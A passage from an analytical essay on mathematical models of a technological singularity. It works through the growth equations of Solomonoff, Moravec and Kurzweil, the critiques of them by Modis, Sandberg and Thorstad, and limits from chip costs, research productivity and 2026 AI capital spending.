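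At that rate C reaches 2 after 5.3 years, when machines contribute as much as people. It reaches 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9 years, six weeks before it becomes infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought a growth factor of at least 100 in these 11 years "very likely".

None of these machines has to be more intelligent than a person, because C rises with the number of researchers. The model therefore avoids Chalmers's question of whether more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. It is Kremer's model with purchases of machines in place of births. Copying makes the machines cheap, since only the first needs training and its memory can then be copied into the others.

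### Testing the assumptions

Births were the weak link in the population model, so the obvious place to look for trouble here is the budget. Suppose that spending shrinks at a steady rate d instead of staying constant. The same steps as before give

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R − d(C − 1).

With R starting at 0.1, this stays positive unless d is above 0.36. The budget would therefore have to fall by about 30% every year to prevent the singularity. If spending stops altogether, C stays constant, but a moderate loss of interest only delays the singularity. Constant spending is probably a cautious assumption, because machines that do useful research would attract more money.

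The model depends much more on the price of computing. If x kept doubling every four years without help from the machines, C would take 30 years instead of 11 to reach 100. Solomonoff called the continued fall in cost the critical part. Past progress had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He saw enough new ones coming for "several more orders of magnitude" but admitted that beyond those he had only faith based on past performance.

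A limit on x removes the infinity, because C then grows by the same amount each year. If computing can become at most a thousand times cheaper than at the start, C still reaches 100 after 11.3 years, less than half a year later than with no limit. If it can become only ten times cheaper, C gains one community a year once computing reaches that limit, and takes 104 years to reach 100. The objection that nothing can improve forever therefore refutes Solomonoff's forecast of hundredfold growth only if the limit is fairly close.

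Research might also get harder as computers improve, and ten thousand copies of one machine might waste effort by having the same ideas. If the growth rate of x is A·C^m/x^n, where m below 1 represents duplicated work and n above 0 represents rising difficulty, the growth exponent for C changes from 2 to (1 + m)/(1 + n). There is a singularity if m is greater than n. With no duplication (m = 1), preventing a singularity requires each doubling of x to at least halve the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. If m is 0.5, a 29% reduction per doubling is enough. In this model, duplication alone can't prevent a singularity, and neither can a mild rise in difficulty, but the two together might.

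In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity does much more than n times as much science, because its parts can exchange ideas in full detail, while scientists have to talk. He thought two experts sharing one head would achieve more than two working in the same room. This is plausible for one large machine, but his equations describe a fixed budget buying more and more separate capacity, and he gave no figures for the gain.

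The least realistic assumption seems to be that researchers need only computing power. As C rises from 10 to 100, x has to rise a hundredfold, and the equations allow just over a year for this, compared with almost 27 years at the old pace. During that year people and machines would have to invent several generations of hardware, build factories for each, and manufacture and install the results. The model sets no minimum time for any of these steps. More researchers can shorten the thinking, but not physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. Programs could improve without new factories, but the equations leave this out because x measures only hardware.

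Sandberg notes that Solomonoff's model begins when machines come near to human ability, and that earlier computers add almost nothing to the community. In practice, computers were already helping engineers design circuits in 1985, and a machine can be superb at one part of research while useless at another. A real transition would therefore start earlier and more gradually than the model's. The equations also don't predict how long people will take to build the first machine with human ability, which Good had got wrong, so Solomonoff had to rely on judgment for that.

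### The milestones

Solomonoff called the 1956 Dartmouth meeting Milestone A and described six more milestones. The dates below come from adding up the intervals he considered likely, counting his "few years" before Milestone E as three.

| Milestone | Interval | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 2 to 25 years from 1985 | 1987–2010 |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
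| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| E: near-human problem solving in some fields, such as mathematics | a few years after C and D | 1995–2023 |
| F: the capacity of the computer science community | about 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
| G: many times that capacity | about 11 years after F | 2016–2044 |

He allowed that B might take as long as 50 years, which would make every date in the last column later, with B as late as 2035 and G as late as 2069. The ranges are so wide that it would be hard for them to be wrong, but they have held up much better than Good's guess of 1978.

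AI has clearly reached milestone D. Language models can read almost any English text, and they learned to do so from examples. Solomonoff had thought learning from examples was essential because people could never program every shade of meaning by hand. AI has also reached C, in the sense that AI systems do useful work on the software that trains their successors. In 1985 the best attempts had failed. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, could not improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko could not find good rules of thumb for itself. In mathematics and programming, machines had arguably reached E by December 2026.

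However, Solomonoff got the order of the milestones wrong. He considered B, a general theory of problem solving, "the most critical bottleneck" and complained that graduate students were leaving theory for commercial work on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules. The later milestones were reached without a general theory that researchers agree on. He had allowed for something "superficially like" E without one, but he expected it to have serious limitations.

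It is harder to say whether F has arrived. Solomonoff allowed ten years between E and F for building ten thousand machines, but companies can now run thousands of copies of a trained model almost as soon as they have one. Ten thousand copies of a program that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others may accomplish much less than ten thousand computer scientists, though. G, as Solomonoff described it, has not arrived. He compared it to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear energy, lasers and computers all appearing in a single year, and nothing comparable happened in 2026.

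His hardware prices separately imply more precise dates, with the model starting in 2025 and reaching infinity in 2036. On this schedule, the community would have grown by only 17% by December 2026, too little for anyone to notice, so it would be too early to judge the model.

The schedule assumes a budget of $10 million a year, though, and companies now spend well over ten thousand times as much on computers for AI. With R at 1,000 instead of 0.1, the equation reaches infinity in two months. This hasn't happened, even though much of the software for it seems to exist. One possible reason is that an artificial researcher needs far more hardware than Solomonoff guessed. He wrote in his afterthoughts that his estimate might be 3 to 10 times too low, but an error of that size would add only months at such a budget. The better explanation is probably that today's systems can't yet replace researchers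 in every part of the work, and that research needs more than computing power.

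## Double-exponential models, 1993–2003

Solomonoff's 1985 equations went to infinity. The idea got its present name from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay without equations that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway".

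Vinge restated the argument and added that each round of improvement would be shorter than the last. He argued that superhuman intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Shorter rounds alone don't determine the growth curve, because infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if they shorten fast enough. Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway", and by "singularity" he meant a point where people's models of the world stop working, not an infinite quantity. Sandberg suggested reading him as describing exponential growth in which new technology shortens the doubling time, and noted that whether anything becomes infinite depends on the exact formula.

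Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. If the brain was a far more powerful computer than most researchers believed, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design. Processor clock speeds did level off in about 2005, but the cause was heat, and engineers kept improving chips in other ways.

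Vinge distinguished the speed of thought from its quality. He considered a human-like mind running very fast only "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who turned the argument into equations, used the speed of computers and the knowledge needed to build them, neither of which measures the quality of the machines' thinking.

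### Moravec's three cases

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, related the speed of computers, V, to the world's knowledge, W. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. For example, a better sorting method might halve the work in a calculation, and a better chip layout might double the computing done by the same number of parts. Together they would make the computer four times as fast, and two more such discoveries would make it sixteen times as fast.

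The outcome depends on who adds to the knowledge.

If people alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 in suitable units. Knowledge grows linearly, W = t, and computing speed grows exponentially, V = e^t. This exponential growth is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power that engineers had observed for decades.

If computers alone add to W, at a rate proportional to their speed V, then dW/dt = V. Since V = e^W, dV/dt = V·dW/dt = V². The growth exponent is 2, and the solution is the hyperbola V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity and zero at it.

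Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and so dV/dt = V + V². As with the hyperbola in the first section, it is easier to track 1/V. The quantity 1/V + 1 shrinks exponentially, as e^(−t), which gives

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

The table assumes that people alone would double the speed of computers every two years. It compares that progress with what people and computers would achieve together, and time is counted back from the date of the singularity. V = 1 is the speed at which computers add as much knowledge as people do.

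| Time before the singularity | V, people alone | V, people and computers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 10 years | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 0.97 | 34 |

Twenty years before the end, the computers' contribution has raised V by 0.1 per cent. Computers match people only two years before the end, exactly one doubling time under the old law. Until then, an engineer would see Moore's law continuing, perhaps slightly ahead of schedule.

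The early years would look almost the same if growth were going to level off. Changing the plus sign in V + V² to a minus gives the logistic equation, which describes growth with a ceiling. Twenty years before the date in question, V is 1/1023 on the curve that goes to infinity, 1/1024 on the steady exponential curve and 1/1025 on the logistic curve.

### Weakening the feedback

Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, but still got a singularity when he replaced e^W with e raised to the square root of W, or even to the fourth root.

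The date of the singularity does depend on the exponent, though. Suppose that computers do all the work, starting from W = 0, and that the first unit of knowledge would take them a year at their starting speed. The integral from the first section then puts the singularity at 1 year for e^W, 2 years if the exponent is the square root of W, 24 years if it is the fourth root, and 3.6 million years if it is the tenth root. Whether a model has a singularity can therefore matter much less than when it occurs.

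With V = W, growth is exponential. With V = W², there is again a singularity, and Moravec gave a plausible reason for the square: knowledge both makes each computer faster and increases the number of computers. If people contribute too, dW/dt = 1 + W². The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. In 1999 he found the cases between V = W and V = W² too hard to analyse, and joked that growth there must be "non-computably rapid".

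By 2003 Moravec had explored it. Every exponent above 1 produces a singularity, so he tried multiplying x by something that grows more slowly than any power, its logarithm. As the first section showed, dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) gives a double exponential, which stays finite. He then squared the logarithm:

dx/dt = x(1 + ln² x).

To solve this, let u = ln x. Then u grows at the rate 1 + u², so u = tan t and x = e^(tan t), which also becomes infinite at t = π/2.

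With a factor of 0.1 in front of both equations, x starts by growing at 10% a year, and one curve reaches a singularity in year 15.7. That curve is below the double exponential for most of that time. It has reached only 4.7 in year 10, against 5.6 for the double exponential, but by year 15 it has reached 1.3 million, against 33.

Moravec also found growth laws that are faster than a double exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date. Multiplying by a further logarithm, 1 + ln(1 + ln x), gives a triple exponential. With the same factor of 0.1, it reaches about 10^258 in year 20, when the double exponential has reached 600, but it stays finite at every date. Each added layer of logarithm gives faster growth, still without a singularity. None of these formulas came from measurements of how research works. They show that someone would have to know the strength of the feedback more precisely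 than anyone does to predict a double exponential instead of an infinity.

### Kurzweil's second exponential

Kurzweil (2001) started from data in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotting the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. He found that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

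His explanation was a general law. Evolution, in which he included technology, uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so progress is self-reinforcing. When a method such as shrinking transistors is exhausted, another takes its place. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, which he said produces "a second level of exponential growth".

The equations use the same letters as Moravec's with a weaker assumption. Computing power per dollar, V, is simply proportional to knowledge, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. In suitable units this means dW/dt = aW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil added N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that N grows exponentially too. If N starts at 1 and grows at the rate g, then

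dW/dt = a·N·W, with N = e^(gt).

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is a·e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up this rate from the start gives the logarithm of W, so if W starts at 1,

W = exp[(a/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This solution is a double exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil printed a different one, an exponential raised to a power proportional to t. That equals e raised to a multiple of t², which grows far more slowly. He gave the correct form in 2005 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

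The second exponential comes entirely from N. If spending is constant, g is zero and W grows as e^(at), so the feedback between knowledge and computers supplies only one exponential. With feedback, constant spending and a = 0.1, W reaches 20 in year 30. If spending rises with g = 0.1 but there is no feedback (dW/dt = aN), W also reaches 20. With both feedback and rising spending, it reaches 190 million. The equations don't explain why spending should rise at a steady percentage, because N depends only on the date.

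Sandberg saw no clear reason for that. Better technology makes economies richer, and richer economies can spend more on computers, so N ought to rise with W. If N is proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = aW², and with a = 0.1 knowledge becomes infinite in year 10. Sandberg thought any positive feedback from W to N would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, since in Moravec's equation N rises only as 1 + ln W, and the result is again a double exponential. But the criticism applies to Kurzweil's model, because his equation leaves out a feedback that he included in his own law: people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

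The model also fits his data badly. Kurzweil summarised the twentieth century with the formula

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. The growth rate of S rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2% a year. In his model the growth rate is proportional to N, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold in a century. The 2005 appendix puts it at about a trillion dollars a year. The model therefore implies that people spent nearly $300 billion a year on computing in about 1900, when the notable machines were those that tabulated the US census. Real spending must have risen enormously more than 3.4-fold. If it rose ten-thousandfold (an invented figure, and probably too low), then doubling the spending raised the growth rate by only about 10%, where the model says 100%.

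### The exchange about exponents

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge discussed which equation was justified. By Moravec's account, they considered exponents between 1 and 2, and he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. In remarks that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify any exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds, but thought he could justify an extra logarithm based on the value of networks.

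Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n², because each user gains in proportion to the number of people they can reach. Kurzweil replied that if the internet doubled in size, its value to him would increase but would not double. He guessed that the value to each user grows as log n, which makes the total n·log n. If knowledge, W, behaves like such a network, it grows as dW/dt = W + W ln W, which gives a double exponential. With Metcalfe's n², knowledge would become infinite in a finite time.

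Kurzweil is surely right that doubling the internet doesn't double its value to one person, but this rules out only Metcalfe's rule and leaves many others. When a network grows from a million users to a billion, log n rises by a factor of 1.5, n^0.1 by a factor of 2, and the square of log n by a factor of 2.25. A user could hardly tell these increases apart, yet both n^0.1 and the squared logarithm lead to a singularity. The argument also concerns a network's value to its users, which need not match the speed at which knowledge produces more knowledge.

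His other reason was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine, since matter and energy appear to be finite. The 2005 appendix repeats this and adds that the trends fit a double exponential. But double-exponential growth would also run into finite resources, and not much later. Kurzweil's fitted formula passes 10^50 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2090. According to Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil's forecast for the ultimate computing power was 10^50 "and beyond", so by then a few thousand dollars would buy something near the limit. Every equation in this family must eventually fail, so the failure of one at infinity is a poor reason for preferring another.

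### The quarrel over milestones

Kurzweil also claimed that technical progress as a whole was speeding up, with the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000, but he expected the acceleration itself to increase. His evidence was a plot of the shrinking gaps between great events, from the origin of life to the personal computer.

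Most of those events came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm and had drawn the opposite conclusion from them. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected thirteen lists of turning points since the big bang. The events fell into 28 clusters, ending with the internet and the human genome in about 1995. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years counts as twice the change of one followed by a gap of 100 years. Modis measured nothing except the dates, so "change" on this definition only restates them.

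Modis fitted two curves to the results, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. The bell-shaped curve fitted slightly better, though he admitted this was a weak argument for it. The two curves give very different forecasts, which he published in 2012.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
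| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

The growth Modis calls exponential is exponential in the number of the milestone but hyperbolic in calendar time. Each gap between milestones is about half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would occur before a date in the early 2020s.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objected that Kurzweil had wrongly treated the lists as independent evidence. A Nobel laureate had supplied one list without dates, and Modis had added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil then counted Modis's average of thirteen of the lists as a fifteenth source. These serious faults damage Modis's own fit to the same data just as much.

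Later events have not fit either man's forecasts well. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that the exponential fit required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. In Kurzweil's version, the rate of milestones doubles every decade, so a gap from 1950 to 1995 should have been followed by about eight more milestones by the end of 2026. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts one, artificial intelligence, and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential one. It came 28 years after the internet, which had itself come 46 years after the milestone before it. Modis nevertheless places the present close to the peak, with the next milestone in about 2050.

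His new curve fits the data very closely by the usual statistical measure, but the fit depends on the last few points because every milestone before the Renaissance is almost zero on his scale. Adding or removing one recent event would change the forecast, and there is no rule for deciding which events count.

Modis himself raised the best objection to the whole exercise. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether people notice recent events more simply because they are recent. If historians unintentionally pick events that are each about half as old as the one before, the gaps will halve as they approach the present, and the data will show a hyperbola that becomes infinite on the day the list is made, whether that is in 1500 or in 2000. The milestones in Modis's 2026 list fit this pattern, since each one up to the transistor is between 1.8 and 4 times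 as old as its successor.

### The quarrel over computing per dollar

Calculations per second are much easier to define than milestones, so Kurzweil's plot of the 49 machines is better evidence. Modis objected that the double exponential appeared only because Kurzweil had divided performance by price. Performance rises along one S-curve and price falls along another, and their ratio can bend upwards for a while. Modis was right that the ratio need not follow a double exponential, and it can't keep following one. If performance starts out growing at 30% a year and price eventually falls at 20% a year, the ratio never grows faster than about 63% a year (1.30 divided by 0.80 is 1.625).

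Modis also held that all natural growth follows S-curves. To estimate how much growth remained, he compared cases such as American oil production and world population, and concluded that a trend usually begins to look explosive when it has reached at least a few per cent of its ceiling. By 2012 he put the remaining growth at a factor of 14 at most.

Kurzweil replied, in a response printed with Modis's chapter, that he had made the same point about S-curves himself. Each technology levels off, but a new one has taken over each time, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He said that computing per dollar had improved several billionfold since he was an undergraduate, and that trillionfold improvements were still physically possible. Modis believed that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, and gave the discovery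 of the chemical elements and the building of Italian railways as examples. Both had obvious limits, set by the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. Computing has limits too, but a ceiling based on oil wells doesn't show where they are.

S-curves are also easy to fit too early. In 2012 Modis thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. He expected use outside the United States and the European Union to rise to only 33% in ten years. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet, as do more than two thirds of people worldwide.

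But the double exponential has not held up either. Computing per dollar kept growing enormously, but its growth stopped accelerating. In the 2012 exchange, Kurzweil maintained that it was still speeding up. The 2005 appendix forecasts 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2023. A leading graphics card of that time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second. That is 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, or 1/200 of the forecast. The less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use narrows the gap but does not close it. Growth from the formula's value for 2000 to the card's figure corresponds to a doubling about every 1.6 years, slower than the 1.2 years the formula gives for 2000.

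### Feedback or rising inputs

Even a perfect double exponential would not have shown that computers were improving themselves. The 2005 appendix derives the curve in two ways. The first assumes that spending rises on its own. The second uses the network effect, W + W ln W, in which knowledge speeds up its own growth and spending plays no part. If growth starts at 10% a year in both, and spending in the first also grows by 10% a year, the two derivations give the same curve, exp(e^(0.1t) − 1), so even a perfectly accurate measurement of W could not distinguish them.

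Even with spending measured, the figures would look the same whether spending drove knowledge or knowledge attracted spending, because N equals 1 + ln W at every date on this curve. Telling the two apart would require finding a case where spending changed for an unrelated reason, such as a war or a new tax, and checking whether the growth of knowledge changed with it.

Growth in the number of engineers and in their funding is the likelier explanation for most of the bend in the twentieth century. Kurzweil pointed out that computers helped to design computers in the later decades, but people made the inventions, and there were more engineers with more money in every decade. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), which discusses the same curves, describes each dot as a human story involving venture capital, competition and bankruptcy. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, also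 depends on spending. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his reasoning, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the date comes from combining cheaper computing with rising yearly spending on it.

Sandberg concluded that historical trends of this kind can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Moravec's combined case shows why, since computers account for only a thousandth of the growth in knowledge twenty years before his singularity, and the record up to that point almost entirely reflects what people did.

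## The objection from hardware costs and finite inputs

Rising budgets and growing numbers of engineers probably explain most of the acceleration in twentieth-century computing, and neither can grow forever. The objection has two premises: past exponential progress needed exponentially growing inputs, and no input can grow exponentially for long. If both are true, exponential progress must eventually end, and so must any faster progress.

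The premises leave open how soon an input stops growing and what happens to progress once it does. An input that can double only ten more times is finite, but ten doublings might be enough to take machines far beyond human ability. After that, progress might continue at a steady percentage rate or gradually slow down, which would lead to very different results over a few decades.

### Freezing the input

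Kurzweil's derivation with rising spending makes a simple test case. If knowledge W starts out growing at 10% a year and spending also grows by 10% a year, then

dW/dt = 0.1·e^(0.1t)·W.

Starting from W = 1, knowledge reaches about 600 in year 20 and 190 million in year 30. If spending instead stops rising in year 20, at 7.4 times its starting level, the growth rate stays at 0.1 × 7.4 = 0.74. The logarithm of W then rises by 7.4 over the next ten years, and W reaches only about one million in year 30.

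| Spending stops rising in | Spending in year 30 | W in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Year 10 | 2.7 | 1,280 |
| Year 20 | 7.4 | 960,000 |
| Not before year 30 | 20 | 190 million |

A freeze in year 20 makes W 200 times smaller in year 30 than it would otherwise have been. But W still doubles every 11 months after the freeze, and it reaches 190 million in year 37, seven years later than it would have without the freeze. In this model, finite spending only slows growth from a double exponential to an ordinary exponential.

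The equation favors the optimists' view because it assumes that a fixed budget buys the same percentage improvement every year forever. The history of computer chips suggests that this assumption is wrong.

### Moore's law as a statement about cost

Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, was originally concerned with cost, though people usually quote Moore's law as a statement about the number of transistors on a chip. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost per component. In a small circuit, few components share the cost of the silicon and the package. In a very large one, at least one component is likely to be faulty, which can spoil the whole circuit.

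A simplified calculation shows how the two effects balance. If every circuit costs the same to make and each component has a 2% chance of being faulty, a working component is cheapest in circuits of about 50 components, Moore's figure for 1965. That number would rise to 65,000, his forecast for 1975, if only one component in 65,000 were faulty.

Moore expected the cost of each component to fall to a tenth by 1970. He also expected the number of components per chip that minimized this cost to keep doubling every year. He thought engineering effort alone could make nearly every component work. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. The museum also records that in 1975 he changed the doubling time from one year to two.

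The philosopher Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the cost of a new chip plant has grown into the billions of dollars, which makes it harder to keep meeting hardware targets by spending more. A more expensive plant can still make cheaper components if it makes enough of them. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new plant doubles every four years. If the number of components a plant makes doubles every two years, the plant's cost per component still halves every four years.

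But every four years, customers have to buy four times as many components, and total sales revenue has to double to pay for the plant. A leading plant now costs roughly $20 billion. If costs kept rising at the rate of Rock's law, a plant would cost more than $1 trillion in 23 years, and few companies could afford to build one.

The fall in prices has already slowed. Moore's forecast for 1970 implied that the cost of a component would fall by 37% a year, whereas a halving every two years is a fall of 29%. Computing per dollar in the early 2020s was far below the double exponential that Kurzweil predicted. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s and that most of the others thought it had already ended.

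### Eighteen times the research

Bloom, Jones and two colleagues published the best-known measurements of the inputs in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay would not count as more research. Dividing the growth rate by that number gives research productivity.

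"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tested Moore's law by adding up the research effort of chip companies such as Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments. Transistor density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971, doubling every two years. But by 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so the productivity of each researcher had fallen by a factor of more than 18.

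Density doubled 21 or 22 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. At that rate, ten more doublings would require four times as many researchers as now, and twenty would require sixteen times as many. The estimate is rough, because chip companies also do research that has little to do with density, such as reducing the power a chip uses.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the work, objected to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. The comment called it unsurprising that this should take many more researchers. The objection to the word is fair, since a researcher now adds far more transistors per square millimetre than one in 1971 did. But forecasters still have a problem, because exponential growth requires steady percentage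 gains, and these take more and more people.

Other fields look worse. Thorstad cites figures showing that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Writers on the drug industry call this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* applies the name to chip research too, and argues that falling productivity in that research must be partly responsible for the slower growth of computing power.

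### Jones's equation

One of the four economists, Charles Jones, had already put the problem into an equation. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many models of the time were inconsistent with the record of industrial countries, because they predicted that more researchers would mean a higher growth rate. His own model, in the notation he has used more recently, is

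dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive they are. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how fast percentage improvements get harder to find as A rises. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

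To find the steady growth rate, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology is then

δ·L^λ·A^(−β).

For this to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, L^λ grows by about λn per cent, and if technology grows by g per cent a year, A^β grows by about βg per cent. Setting the two rates equal gives g = (λ/β)·n, so technology cannot keep growing at a steady rate unless the number of researchers keeps growing too.

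*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) estimates β from the figures of Bloom and colleagues, taking λ as 1. For chip density, β is about 0.2, because density grew by 35% a year, the rate of Moore's law, while research effort grew by almost 7%, about a fifth as fast. For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3, so it takes 3% more researchers each year to raise productivity by 1%. If λ were 0.5, both estimates of β would be half as large, because steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β.

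With L constant, the growth exponent p is 1 − β. If β is positive, p is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. The table shows this for chips, starting from a growth rate of 35% a year when the number of researchers stops rising.

| Years after the freeze | Density if growth stays at 35% | Density with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 14 |
| 30 | 36,000 | 290 |
| 50 | 40 million | 1,800 |

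This slowdown is much more serious than the one in Kurzweil's equation. Density still rises 1,800-fold in 50 years, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

Growth in the number of human researchers has also begun to slow. Jones reports that in the United States it fell from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. If the change is permanent, his equation implies that long-run growth will fall by the same proportion, 38%. Including China and Russia alongside the richer countries removes most of the slowdown so far, but populations are starting to shrink in many places.

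When the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose the number falls by 1% a year. An economy whose productivity had been growing by 1% a year, with β = 3, would never exceed 1.6 times its starting level of technology. With the chip figures, the ceiling would be 33,000 times the starting density, or 15 doublings, even though the research input is finite in the same way.

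Human research could also grow for a long time before it ran out of people. Jones puts the number of researchers at fewer than ten million, out of more than seven billion people. At 3% a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 150 years, and it would still leave most people in other work.

### Spending and electricity in 2026

Money is a tighter constraint, because spending on computers for AI has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and the equipment for them, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their planned investment for the year at $720–740 billion, including $220 billion from Amazon. They had invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’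 cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), the total for 2026 is nearly three times that of 2024.

An increase from $410 billion to $740 billion is about 80%. The table continues that growth rate from 2026 and compares the resulting amounts with world output, which is assumed to be $120 trillion in 2026 and to grow by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
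|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion | 5% |
| 2032 | $26 trillion | 16% |
| 2034 | $83 trillion | 47% |
| 2036 | $270 trillion | 139% |

The four companies' spending would exceed world output in 2036. The trend would have to end well before then, because the world invests only about a quarter of its output, including in houses and roads, and the companies would need all of that investment by 2033. But the date depends heavily on the growth rate. At 20% a year, spending would not exceed world output until the 2060s.

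The companies were already short of cash in the summer of 2026. *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, put their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, at a ten-year low of $7 billion. Alphabet had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public. In three months, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also took on nearly $900 billion of new commitments, some for many years of rent and electricity. The Next Web reported that Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative by late October.

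Revenue is also growing and could pay for further investment. In the quarter 财联社 described, revenue rose by 82% at Google's cloud business, 43% at Microsoft's and 37% at Amazon's. Google's cloud business grew about as fast as the companies' spending, while the other two lagged well behind. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned that a new data centre usually takes about two years to start earning money. If AI keeps bringing in more revenue, spending depends partly on the technology, which is the feedback Kurzweil's equation left out. Investors and lenders can still decide not to wait for that revenue.

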